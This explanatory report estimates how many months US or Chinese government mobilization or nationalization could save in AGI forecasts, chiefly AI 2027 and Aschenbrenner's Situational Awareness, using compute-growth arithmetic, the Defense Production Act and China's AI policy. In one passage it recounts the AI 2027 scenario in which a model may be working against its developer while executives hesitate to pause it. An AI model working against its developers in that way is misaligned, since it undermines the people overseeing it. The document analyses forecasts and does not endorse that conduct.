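# Speedups from Government Mobilization and Nationalization in AGI Scenario Forecasts

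## What a speedup from government action means and how to measure it

In several well-known forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do, the US or Chinese government funds the strongest AI projects, merges them or takes them over. State mobilization covers all such measures, from funding to legal orders to direct control, and nationalization is its strongest form. Consolidation, one such measure, brings the chips, staff and research of several companies into a single project. Forecasters tend to assume that these measures speed up AGI development, but readers often have to work out from other figures how many months they would save.

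A scenario forecast is a dated story about one possible future, which its writers offer as a prediction. Policy institutes also write scenarios to help officials test their policies against different futures, such as the five in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is meant to predict accurately. Its writers are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

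Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter on government, *The Project*, predicts some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The third forecast is conditional. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how much computing power a national project could assemble, but they say they are not predicting one.

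These writers seldom give speed as their main reason for government involvement. Aschenbrenner argues for it largely because of Chinese espionage, safety and the question of who should command a system far more capable than people, though he also cites the race against China. In *AI 2027*, officials take notice when a model can hack almost as well as the best humans, and they tighten control after Chinese spies steal it. Berg and Ho start from an existing proposal, the crash program for AGI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation in November 2024. A government that steps in to guard secrets may well slow the work, so a speedup can be negative.

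### Units and milestones

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and carry out experiments. The arithmetic in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Forecasters measure the capacity to do arithmetic by counting chips. Because chips differ, they convert the count into H100-equivalents, each with the capacity of one Nvidia H100 processor. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, converts by rated processing performance and leaves out chips less than roughly a quarter as efficient as the H100. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilization, it would perform roughly 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a hundred days, so some 6,000 H100s could have trained GPT-4 in that time.

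The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a company a multiplier of 5 if it makes as much progress in one week with AI help as it would in five weeks without. The measure includes the time experiments take to run, so very fast coding alone does not raise it proportionally. It covers only algorithmic improvements, not growth in compute. The multiplier is a relative speed, so a multiplier of 100 would also bring researchers to diminishing returns 100 times sooner.

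A claim that a government action "saves six months" is incomplete without a milestone. The two that matter here are the superhuman coder and superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that does all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. The full definition requires that 5% of the company's compute be enough to run 30 times as many such agents as the company has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to multiply algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because someone still has to choose experiments and wait for the results. Superintelligence is an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. *AI 2027* puts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027.

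### What the Defense Production Act allows

*AI 2027* and Berg and Ho both rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law that lets the President direct and prioritize private production for national defense. The original 1950 act had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and set prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

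Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities, and give a contract a priority rating that obliges the supplier to fill that order ahead of others. Title III provides money to expand domestic production. Title VII lets competing firms enter "voluntary agreements" with the government. President Trump invoked that provision for munitions makers in June 2026. It allows them to cooperate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

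A priority rating could move one data center to the front of the queue for chips or gas turbines, but it would not increase the number of chips that factories make that month. Title III money could increase chip output, but that would take the years needed to build a new plant. *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) describes DPA money going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, which shows that the funding power covers energy as well as weapons. Voluntary agreements are the most obvious way for AI companies to pool research without merging.

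In *AI 2027* the White House draws up a plan to use the DPA to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to the leader, and Berg and Ho write that the law can requisition the means of generating energy. Both claims are doubtful because the DPA's requisition title lapsed in 1953. A government lawyer might stretch the allocation power to cover the use of a data center, but handing the building and its chips to a competitor would be much harder to justify. *AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that the plan would be a "political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, though it suggests the government might buy them off.

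The DPA also needs regular renewal. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them by five years. The President signed a stopgap law on September 2. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of that law's extensions includes one for the DPA, alongside others that run to December 11, 2026. The powers had already lapsed once, in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place rated orders under certain existing ones.

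### Share, pace and date

In discussions of government AI projects, it is easy to confuse a larger share of the world's compute, a faster rate of research, and an earlier arrival date. One passage of *AI 2027*, set in August 2027, gives figures for all three, comparing DeepCent, the fictional Chinese national champion, with OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. DeepCent has 10% of the world's compute to OpenBrain's 20%, does research at about half OpenBrain's pace, and is two months behind.

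No simple rule converts one of these figures into another. The two-month lag depends heavily on DeepCent having stolen an American model earlier that year, which a chip count would not show. A share of compute also doesn't translate directly into a pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder in March 2027, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast because experiments and research judgment limit it. A share can also rise without any new chips when consolidation moves existing ones from several owners to one.

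A faster pace saves time in proportion to the work still left. If a project has W months of work left at its current pace and that pace is multiplied by r, it saves W × (1 − 1/r) months. Doubling the pace saves six months when a year of work is left, but only one month when two months are left. If a forecast has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, the same government action can save a lot of time in 2026 but very little in late 2027.

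A speedup is the difference between two arrival dates, one with the government measure and one without it. A revised forecast can therefore look like a speedup or a delay when it is neither. For example, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's earlier model did. That revision moves both dates, and the gap between them may or may not have changed.

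### Converting chips into months

Compute for AI grows quickly without any government project, and this makes it possible to express a sudden jump in months. Suppose a project's compute normally grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g^t. If a merger multiplies the project's compute by k overnight, the merger has done the work of t years of ordinary growth, where g^t = k. Taking logarithms and converting to months:

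months of normal growth = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

If compute normally quadruples every year (g = 4) and the merger quadruples it at once (k = 4), the speedup is 12 months. Berg and Ho's figures fit this. They estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five, for a speedup of about a year.

The result depends a good deal on g. Epoch AI uses a yearly growth factor of 4 for the compute in the largest training runs. Dean projects that the leading company's total compute will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of 2.25.

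| Jump in compute (k) | g = 4 | g = 3.4 | g = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6.8 months | 10.3 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 13.6 months | 20.5 months |
| 10 times | 19.9 months | 22.6 months | 34.1 months |

g should be the growth rate of the quantity that jumped, which for a single project is usually 4 or 3.4. Using the world growth rate for one company's chips would overstate the speedup by half or more.

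The formula also gives the lead only on the day of the merger. Dean gets his 3.4 by multiplying growth in the world's chips (2.25) by growth in the leading company's share of them (1.5). A project that has absorbed its rivals has few left to gain share from, so its compute may grow at closer to the world rate, while without a merger the leader would have kept gaining share. At those rates, a fourfold advantage would shrink to about 2.7-fold after a year, and the lead would fall from 13.6 months to just under ten.

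*AI 2027* attributes about half of recent AI progress to more compute and about half to better algorithms. By that estimate, a project that receives a year's worth of compute growth overnight gains only about 6 months of total progress, because it still has to find the year's algorithmic improvements. Similarly, the AI Futures Project converts a tenfold speedup in algorithms into a fivefold speedup overall, since compute keeps growing at its ordinary rate.

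The halving is a rule of thumb, and it could be too high or too low. It probably undervalues extra compute in one respect, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and in *AI 2027* a shortage of chips for experiments is what most limits research. But a lead in normal progress saves less calendar time once AI has sped up research. At a multiplier of 10, a company makes about five years of normal progress in a year, so it makes six months of normal progress in little more than one month. Unless the added chips also raise the multiplier, a merger at that stage brings superintelligence forward by weeks.

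### Argued or asserted

Four questions separate a speedup that a forecaster has argued for from one that he has only asserted.

A forecaster who predicts a speedup should be able to name its mechanism, meaning what the government would do and which delay that would remove. Priority access to gas turbines, for example, would speed up a data center delayed by a lack of power, but would do little if the chips had not arrived.

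A speedup must be stated in months or years, or as a number that can be converted into them. The seizure plan in *AI 2027* would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. Because this figure is a share of compute, any speedup taken from it is implied and depends on the conversion above as well as on the scenario.

A speedup from government action has to be measured against what private companies would have done anyway. Dean expects commercial investment to raise the leading company's share of world compute from about 5% at the end of 2024 to around 20% by the end of 2027, so a state project that reached 20% at the same time would have saved no time. The baseline also has to be neutral about government. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, assumes no government slowdown, so its dates already exclude one possible effect of government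 action.

Data on chip sales or the record of an earlier crash program would be stronger evidence for an estimated speedup than a forecaster's sense of what is plausible, and even a detailed model may depend heavily on such judgments. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to *Takeoff Forecast* that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Their median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A speedup of a few months could still be real despite this uncertainty, but the evidence for it would have to come from something other than the forecast date.

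## Situational Awareness: a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects officials in Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. By 2028 or 2029, he expects an intelligence explosion to be under way, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. He forecasts superintelligence by 2030. These dates are loose, since at one point he has the project running as early as late 2026, and he warns that much depends on when a consensus forms and what warning signs appear.

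He expects the alarm to build gradually. By 2025 or 2026, AI would earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat PhDs at raw problem-solving. A year or two later, AI agents would start to automate software engineering widely. At some point he expects a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own. Officials might also discover that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories, and he thinks this discovery is fairly likely to be a major factor in the final decision.

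### What the project would look like

Aschenbrenner says the government might employ the researchers directly, but he expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government would form a joint venture. The laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. He concedes in a footnote that private companies would then have a role that is unprecedented for a weapon of mass destruction. Under this plan, the government would mobilize and consolidate the industry, but it may stop short of nationalizing it.

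A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The project would build a trillion-dollar cluster, a group of linked chips for training a single model, in record time. Its leader would have to put the American economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of GPUs, the processors AI companies use. Aschenbrenner also wants allies in the project: Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and NATO countries for their industry. Companies would develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

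### Whether the dates depend on the project

The date for AGI comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in the series. Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which is raw compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, and counts it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He finds that training compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together these trends would add four orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4. He estimates a gain of three to six by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five, a 100,000-fold increase.

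*Situational Awareness* likens the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. That step took an increase in effective compute of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. The essay forecasts another step of that size, along with "unhobbling", its term for improvements that let a model do things like use a computer or work on one problem for weeks. Together, these would produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

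Private companies supply all of the growth in this calculation. Aschenbrenner thinks it very likely that one of them will have a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, and he finds a $100 billion cluster plausible, partly because of rumors about Microsoft and OpenAI. He acknowledges that his estimates are very uncertain, since developers might run out of training data. Kannegieter (2024) objects in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the assumptions behind the forecast of AGI by 2027 need more scrutiny. If he is right, AGI will arrive later whether or not there is a government project.

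The second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, covers the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, which he thinks could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In the fastest version, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In a slower version, the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate, and the dates nearly match those of the government project.

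| Years | Automated research | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | AI engineers with blind spots speed up work 1.5 to 2 times | Alarm in Washington |
| 2027/28 | AI can do over 90% of research; progress is at least 3 times as fast | The project begins |
| 2028/29 | Progress is at least 10 times as fast and leads to superintelligence | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | — | Superintelligence |

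Aschenbrenner's argument for the research dates doesn't rely on a government project, yet it puts superintelligence at least as early as *The Project* does. Taken literally, the dates imply that superintelligence arrives about a year later with the project. That difference means little, because elsewhere in the same essay he puts superintelligence at "the end of the decade".

The trillion-dollar cluster is the part of the plan most likely to need public money. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner extrapolates the largest training clusters from about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He says it will "perhaps" take a national consortium, and that national security could motivate a government project if commercial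 returns did not. But he gets the 2030 date by extending the existing trend. He also thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing only about $100 billion or less, so the larger one would matter mainly for superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's case for private financing depends on revenue. He extrapolated that a big technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *How Did Leopold Do* (2026), an assessment done largely by Anthropic's Claude model, calls this his clearest miss, since the company with the most AI revenue was at $60 billion in March 2026. A shortfall like that would leave more for a government to fund.

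Aschenbrenner gives no date for AGI in a world without the project. He is unsure only whether the government will step in a couple of years early or in the middle of the intelligence explosion. In the late case, private laboratories have already reached AGI and begun the explosion on their own. He objects that this would be far more chaotic and that spies would already have the secrets. He does not say that AGI would come later, so the project's speedup to AGI itself looks close to zero in his forecast.

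### His reasons for government control

Aschenbrenner's main argument for the project is security rather than speed, and he writes that security is in some sense enough on its own to make the project necessary. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model, and he expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing them its top priority. He thinks a private company probably could not withstand that even with a serious effort, so the government would have to supply extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for data centers. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he says that the laboratories treat security as an afterthought. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to a course page at Aalborg University.

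On the chain of command, he argues that no chief executive should control a technology that might let its owner overthrow the government. Courts, laws and military norms have long restrained the people who command nuclear weapons, he argues, while the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories failed their first test. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a reader's summary of the series, gives security and the need to restrain private actors as the reasons the government will nationalize AGI research.

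The safety argument for a government project implies slower development, because such a project would make delays easier to impose. Aschenbrenner fears that competing laboratories would race through the intelligence explosion, and he wants someone to have the authority to stop them. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run for three months because safety measurements look ambiguous. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he suggests that the United States may need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

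He also wants the government to stabilize international relations by protecting data centers from attack and keeping superintelligence away from hostile states. He discusses speed mostly in this context. He wants to bring together the best scientists and use every available GPU to win the race against authoritarian powers. *The Project* has separate sections on security, safety and the chain of command, but none on speed.

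Better security could lengthen the US lead over China without making American AGI arrive sooner. Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-month lead, which would leave no margin for safety, with a two-year lead, which would leave time to solve problems. Much of that lead would come from secrecy. He thinks American algorithms may in a few years be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, provided China cannot steal them. At his best guess of five orders of magnitude of progress in four years, a gain of that size takes about 10 to 19 months. Good security could therefore add about 10 to 19 months to the US lead.

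### Whether the project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a prediction. He argues that once officials believe superintelligence will decide wars, they will not leave it to a start-up. If a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, he writes, federal officials would of course step in.

Someone could accept everything Situational Awareness predicts about what AI will be able to do and still doubt that the US government will run an AGI project. Every modern army depends on electricity, yet private companies developed it and still produce most of it. The same is largely true of steel and computing. Governments buy them on the open market and guard only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the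 supply chain the state oversees.

Aschenbrenner's account of unhobbling gives this objection some support. He reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks in a software engineering test on its own, and 14% to 23% as part of a coding agent called Devin. If so much of a model's usefulness comes from the tools and information around it, the military could buy the model from a company and keep its own tools and information secret.

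Those who side with Aschenbrenner answer that the surrounding software isn't worth guarding, because a few engineers can build it in a few months. A rival cannot easily reproduce a training run on a $100 billion cluster, but a spy who steals the weights gets its result for almost nothing. In this respect, a large cluster resembles a uranium enrichment plant more than a power station. American export controls on chips suggest that officials already see clusters in a similar way.

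This is a good answer on theft, but the government could protect the weights without a merger. It could offer a laboratory help with network security in return for a say in its decisions. There are also many arrangements between buying a technology and taking it over. For example, the Defense Department paid for the early internet, while universities did most of the work.

The government might also act too late. Officials might not be frightened until AI can already do AI research, and by then other companies and countries might have the chips and methods to build their own. Officials would have more time if AI learned to do long, routine jobs several years before it could do research. They might use those years to take control of the largest data centers and restrict what AI anyone could train, which would delay advanced AI.

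Some federal involvement therefore seems very likely, but a merger is much less certain. The difference affects any speedup, because a security agreement or a seat on a company's board adds no chips or researchers.

Aschenbrenner presented the series in September 2024 in a conversation with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford. The talk's abstract, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), repeats the essays' summaries, including AGI by 2027. He has money at stake in the private build-out. In the month the essays came out, Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI, and noted that he relied on a good deal of speculation. Aalborg University puts the assets of his fund, Situational Awareness LP, at over $1.5 billion.

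### How much time the project would save

The clearest way the government could speed up AGI in the series is by expanding the electricity supply. Aschenbrenner thinks power is probably the biggest constraint on supply, and he says permits, utility regulation and environmental review stretch projects from a few years to a decade or more. He wants exemptions from these rules and federal authority over land and rights of way. He argues that natural gas could then power even the 100-gigawatt cluster. He calculates that this would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year, and efficient gas plants, which take about two years to build.

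Permits cause only part of the delay, however. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports that waiting times for large gas turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers have sold all their output through 2027. Exemptions from environmental rules would not increase that supply. Aschenbrenner's proposals on power also do not depend on a merger or a secure site. He expects that without these reforms companies would build the clusters in the Middle East, so the reforms may change where AGI gets built more than when.

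Pooling chips is a second mechanism. Aschenbrenner thinks a shortage of compute for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck in an intelligence explosion, and a merged project would have more compute than any one company. He doesn't convert this advantage into months, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He expects only two or three leading companies by the time clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If they were of equal size, a merger would double or triple the compute available to one project. He projects that compute will grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, so the merger would equal 7 to 11 months of normal compute growth.

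He credits algorithms with at least half of AI progress, so the merger would add at most about four to six months of progress overall. It would save less calendar time because he expects it in 2027 or 2028, when AI has already sped up progress at least threefold. At that pace, a company would make up four to six months of normal progress in one or two months. This implied speedup could be too low if the extra chips also made the automated researchers more productive.

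It is harder to show that the project would speed up industrial production. Aschenbrenner wants a wartime economy to produce hundreds of millions of GPUs, but he expects the market to produce at least as many without one. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects worldwide shipments of about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and several hundred million in 2030, with annual investment rising from about $2 trillion to $8 trillion. Output on that scale would require dozens of new chip factories at around $20 billion each. A project that began in 2027 or 2028 would have little time to raise output further before 2030.

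Government money might make a larger difference if AGI proved harder to build than Aschenbrenner expects. He thinks spending on a single cluster can't go much beyond $1 trillion, and that progress will slow sharply in the 2030s if AGI has not arrived by then. A government that spent more than companies could afford might then bring AGI years sooner. But he says the limit comes from the size of the economy as well as from company budgets, so it would constrain a government too.

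Aschenbrenner supports his private-sector trends with data, including public prices for using AI models and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. But he relies on historical analogy for the speed of a government project, mainly to the Manhattan Project and the response to Covid. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" again, and cites the physicist Leo Szilard's belief that slow officials had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year.

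## AI 2027: China nationalizes its AI research

In *AI 2027*, China is the first country to take over its AI industry. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent, its best AI company, is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has long preferred factories to software and distrusted software companies, but hawks in his party warn that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalize Chinese AI research.

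By August 2027 China's lag has fallen to two months, partly because China has also stolen OpenBrain's best model. The AI Futures Project does not estimate how much of the gain comes from nationalization and how much from theft.

### How the program grows

The nationalization takes about a year. It starts with a system for sharing information between companies. At first they exchange only ideas, because most are busy finishing existing work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide up tasks, so one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. Eventually all the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

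The state also sets up a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data center and secure housing and offices for researchers. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the CDZ. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes to the scenario that these shares aren't higher because Chinese companies need many of their existing chips for things like social networks' recommendation algorithms, other existing chips sit in small clusters far apart, and companies have promised some of the new chips to other uses. The CDZ's share of new chips passes 90% by the end of 2026 and approaches 100% by the following summer.

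| | Mid-2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI compute (H100-equivalents) | 3 million | about 5 million | about 8.3 million |
| Share in the CDZ | — | 40% | 60% |
| Compute in the CDZ (H100-equivalents) | — | 2 million | 5 million |
| Power draw of the CDZ | — | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| DeepCent's lag | 6 months | — | 2 months |

The national totals for 2027 are calculated by dividing the CDZ's compute by its share of China's compute. Based on these totals, nearly all of the CDZ's growth comes from new chips. China gains about 2 million H100-equivalents between mid-2026 and February 2027, and 80% to 90% of that would supply most of the CDZ. It gains another 3.3 million by August, while the CDZ grows by 3 million. Nationalization changes who uses these chips but doesn't produce more of them. China's share of world compute falls from 12% to 10%.

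In mid-2026, the CDZ can already power the world's largest single cluster, but China needs at least another year to get enough chips to use that capacity. One or two American companies still have more compute, spread over several sites.

Some of the figures conflict. In the main story, almost all of China's compute goes to DeepCent by August 2027, but in the notes, the CDZ has 60% and DeepCent's other sites have another 15%. With 75% of China's compute, DeepCent would have about 7.5% of the world's compute, and OpenBrain would have 2.7 times as much as DeepCent rather than twice as much. In the short summary of *AI 2027*, the CDZ alone has 10% of world compute in 2026, about as much as a leading American laboratory, but the other figures imply that it has only about 6% even in August 2027.

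### What nationalization and theft each contribute

In August 2027, AI makes DeepCent's algorithmic research 10 times as fast and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast. DeepCent's overall pace is half of OpenBrain's, mainly because it has less compute.

Much of DeepCent's speed comes from Agent-2, an OpenBrain model whose weights Chinese intelligence steals in February 2027. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain. The attackers use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers, and they copy a piece of the model from each in under two hours. China wants the model because it is falling behind on algorithms, even though nationalization has already begun.

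The theft also makes China's chips more useful. DeepCent has to combine several kinds of chip, many of them worse than those in American data centers, and its training software is slow and prone to failure. Agent-2 fixes much of this within about a month, and DeepCent then uses its chips almost as efficiently as American companies do. Some of the benefit of pooling China's chips therefore depends on the stolen model. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the theft reduces the American lead.

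The scenario's multipliers give a rough estimate of what each contributed. OpenBrain's multiplier is 2 in late 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it is still 3 in February and reaches 6 in April, 8 in May and 17 in July, OpenBrain makes 48 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress between the start of February and the start of August. If the theft brings DeepCent level with OpenBrain at the start of February, and DeepCent then works at half OpenBrain's pace, it makes 24 months' worth by the start of August. OpenBrain reached that point around June 10, so DeepCent is about 1.7 months behind, close to the two months in the scenario.

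We can remove nationalization from this calculation by assuming that DeepCent would have had half as much compute without it and would have worked at a quarter of OpenBrain's pace. We can remove the theft by assuming that DeepCent would still have been six months behind at the start of February.

| DeepCent's lag in August 2027 | With nationalization | Without nationalization |
|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 | 1.7 months | 3.2 months |
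| China does not steal Agent-2 | 3.3 months | 6.3 months |

On these assumptions, nationalization shortens the lag by about a month and a half if China also steals Agent-2, and by about three months if it does not. The theft shortens the lag by about as much.

This probably overstates the effect of nationalization. A lab with half the compute would usually progress at more than half the pace, because extra experiments bring diminishing returns. And without Agent-2, DeepCent would have had only its own weaker models to speed up its research, so it could hardly have maintained half OpenBrain's pace.

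DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months to two, but the gap in technology roughly triples. In the six months before mid-2026, OpenBrain makes about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress, with a multiplier of about 1.5. In the two months before August 2027, it makes about 27 months of such progress.

Nationalization in China also doesn't directly make the first AGI arrive sooner, because OpenBrain builds it. It may do so indirectly by shortening DeepCent's lag. When OpenBrain's safety team asks to stop using a model that may be working against the company, the executives hesitate because DeepCent is just two months behind. They might have been more willing to pause if the lag were longer.

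### The argument behind the shares

In his supplement on compute, Dean explains his estimate of China's total compute but not of the portion that goes to the national project. He estimates that Chinese users had 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024 and will have about 13% at the end of 2027. He expects poor enforcement of American export controls, smuggling and growing domestic production to keep the share roughly steady. He also assumes that Chinese users account for about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore.

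Dean then has China devote 90% of its compute to AGI by the end of 2027, which gives the national effort 12% of the world's compute. He offers no evidence for the 90%, and his starting figures are inconsistent. In one passage, China devotes 20% of its compute to AGI in late 2024, equal to 3% of the world's compute. In another, it devotes 40%, equal to only 2%, which does not fit China's 14% share of the world's compute. The notes to the scenario explain why the state could not take more of China's chips at first, but not how it could take so many so quickly.

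Dean expects Google to increase the share of its compute it uses for AGI from about 30% to 90%, and Meta from about 30% to 80%, without any government telling them to. If AGI came to look valuable enough, Alibaba and Tencent might do the same for commercial reasons. Nationalization would then explain why the separate companies' chips were pooled, but not why more of them were used for AGI.

### What China did in 2025 and 2026

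The Chinese government has spent heavily on AI but has not merged the country's laboratories. Its main program is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, transportation and government, with a target of 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes such targets as vague and hard to measure.

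AI Plus also promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and President Xi Jinping repeated his support for open source in July 2026. A government that planned to pool its best algorithms in secret would be unlikely to encourage companies to publish their models. Rhodium Group thinks Beijing may become less supportive of open models as they become more dangerous.

State money has gone to many companies. enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* ("Xi Jinping"), a Greek account of a New York Times report, cites economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more. At a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026, Xi said that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major projects, which sounds like the leader in the scenario.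 The park, however, houses hundreds of companies, and the city offers them free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. According to the same report, China's leaders prioritize practical applications over AGI.

China's leading developers were still separate companies in October 2026. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion from backers including Tencent. Tencent also develops models, so the deal ties two rivals together, but it falls well short of a merger. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had also started developing their own large language models. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes the domestic competition as brutal, and *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls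 the government's approach "managed pluralism".

The government has gone further in pooling data. In October 2026 it opened the China National Data Group, a central state company in Xiong'an, near Beijing, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*. Its task is to develop data resources and build the infrastructure for sharing them. A separate program, East Data, West Computing, connects computing resources across regions and moves suitable AI training to the west of the country. It spreads the work over many places instead of concentrating it in one, as the CDZ does.

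Beijing supports domestic chips through subsidies and its influence over buyers. The latest round of its semiconductor fund, Big Fund III, has $47.5 billion. Rhodium Group writes that Beijing earlier reportedly ordered telecom operators to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and later more than 90% for 5G. Such a rule guarantees Chinese manufacturers a market without merging them. Applied to chips, it could slow AI developers in the short run, because they would have to train models on worse hardware.

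### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on which chips they include. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and their share had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes.

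| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI developers need and also reached 2.8 million. He warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

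The figures for smuggling and renting are the least certain. For smuggling alone, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts also disagree about how to convert Chinese-made chips to H100-equivalents. Kokotajlo and Lifland count Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.4 of an H100, while ChinaTalk's numbers imply almost 0.8.

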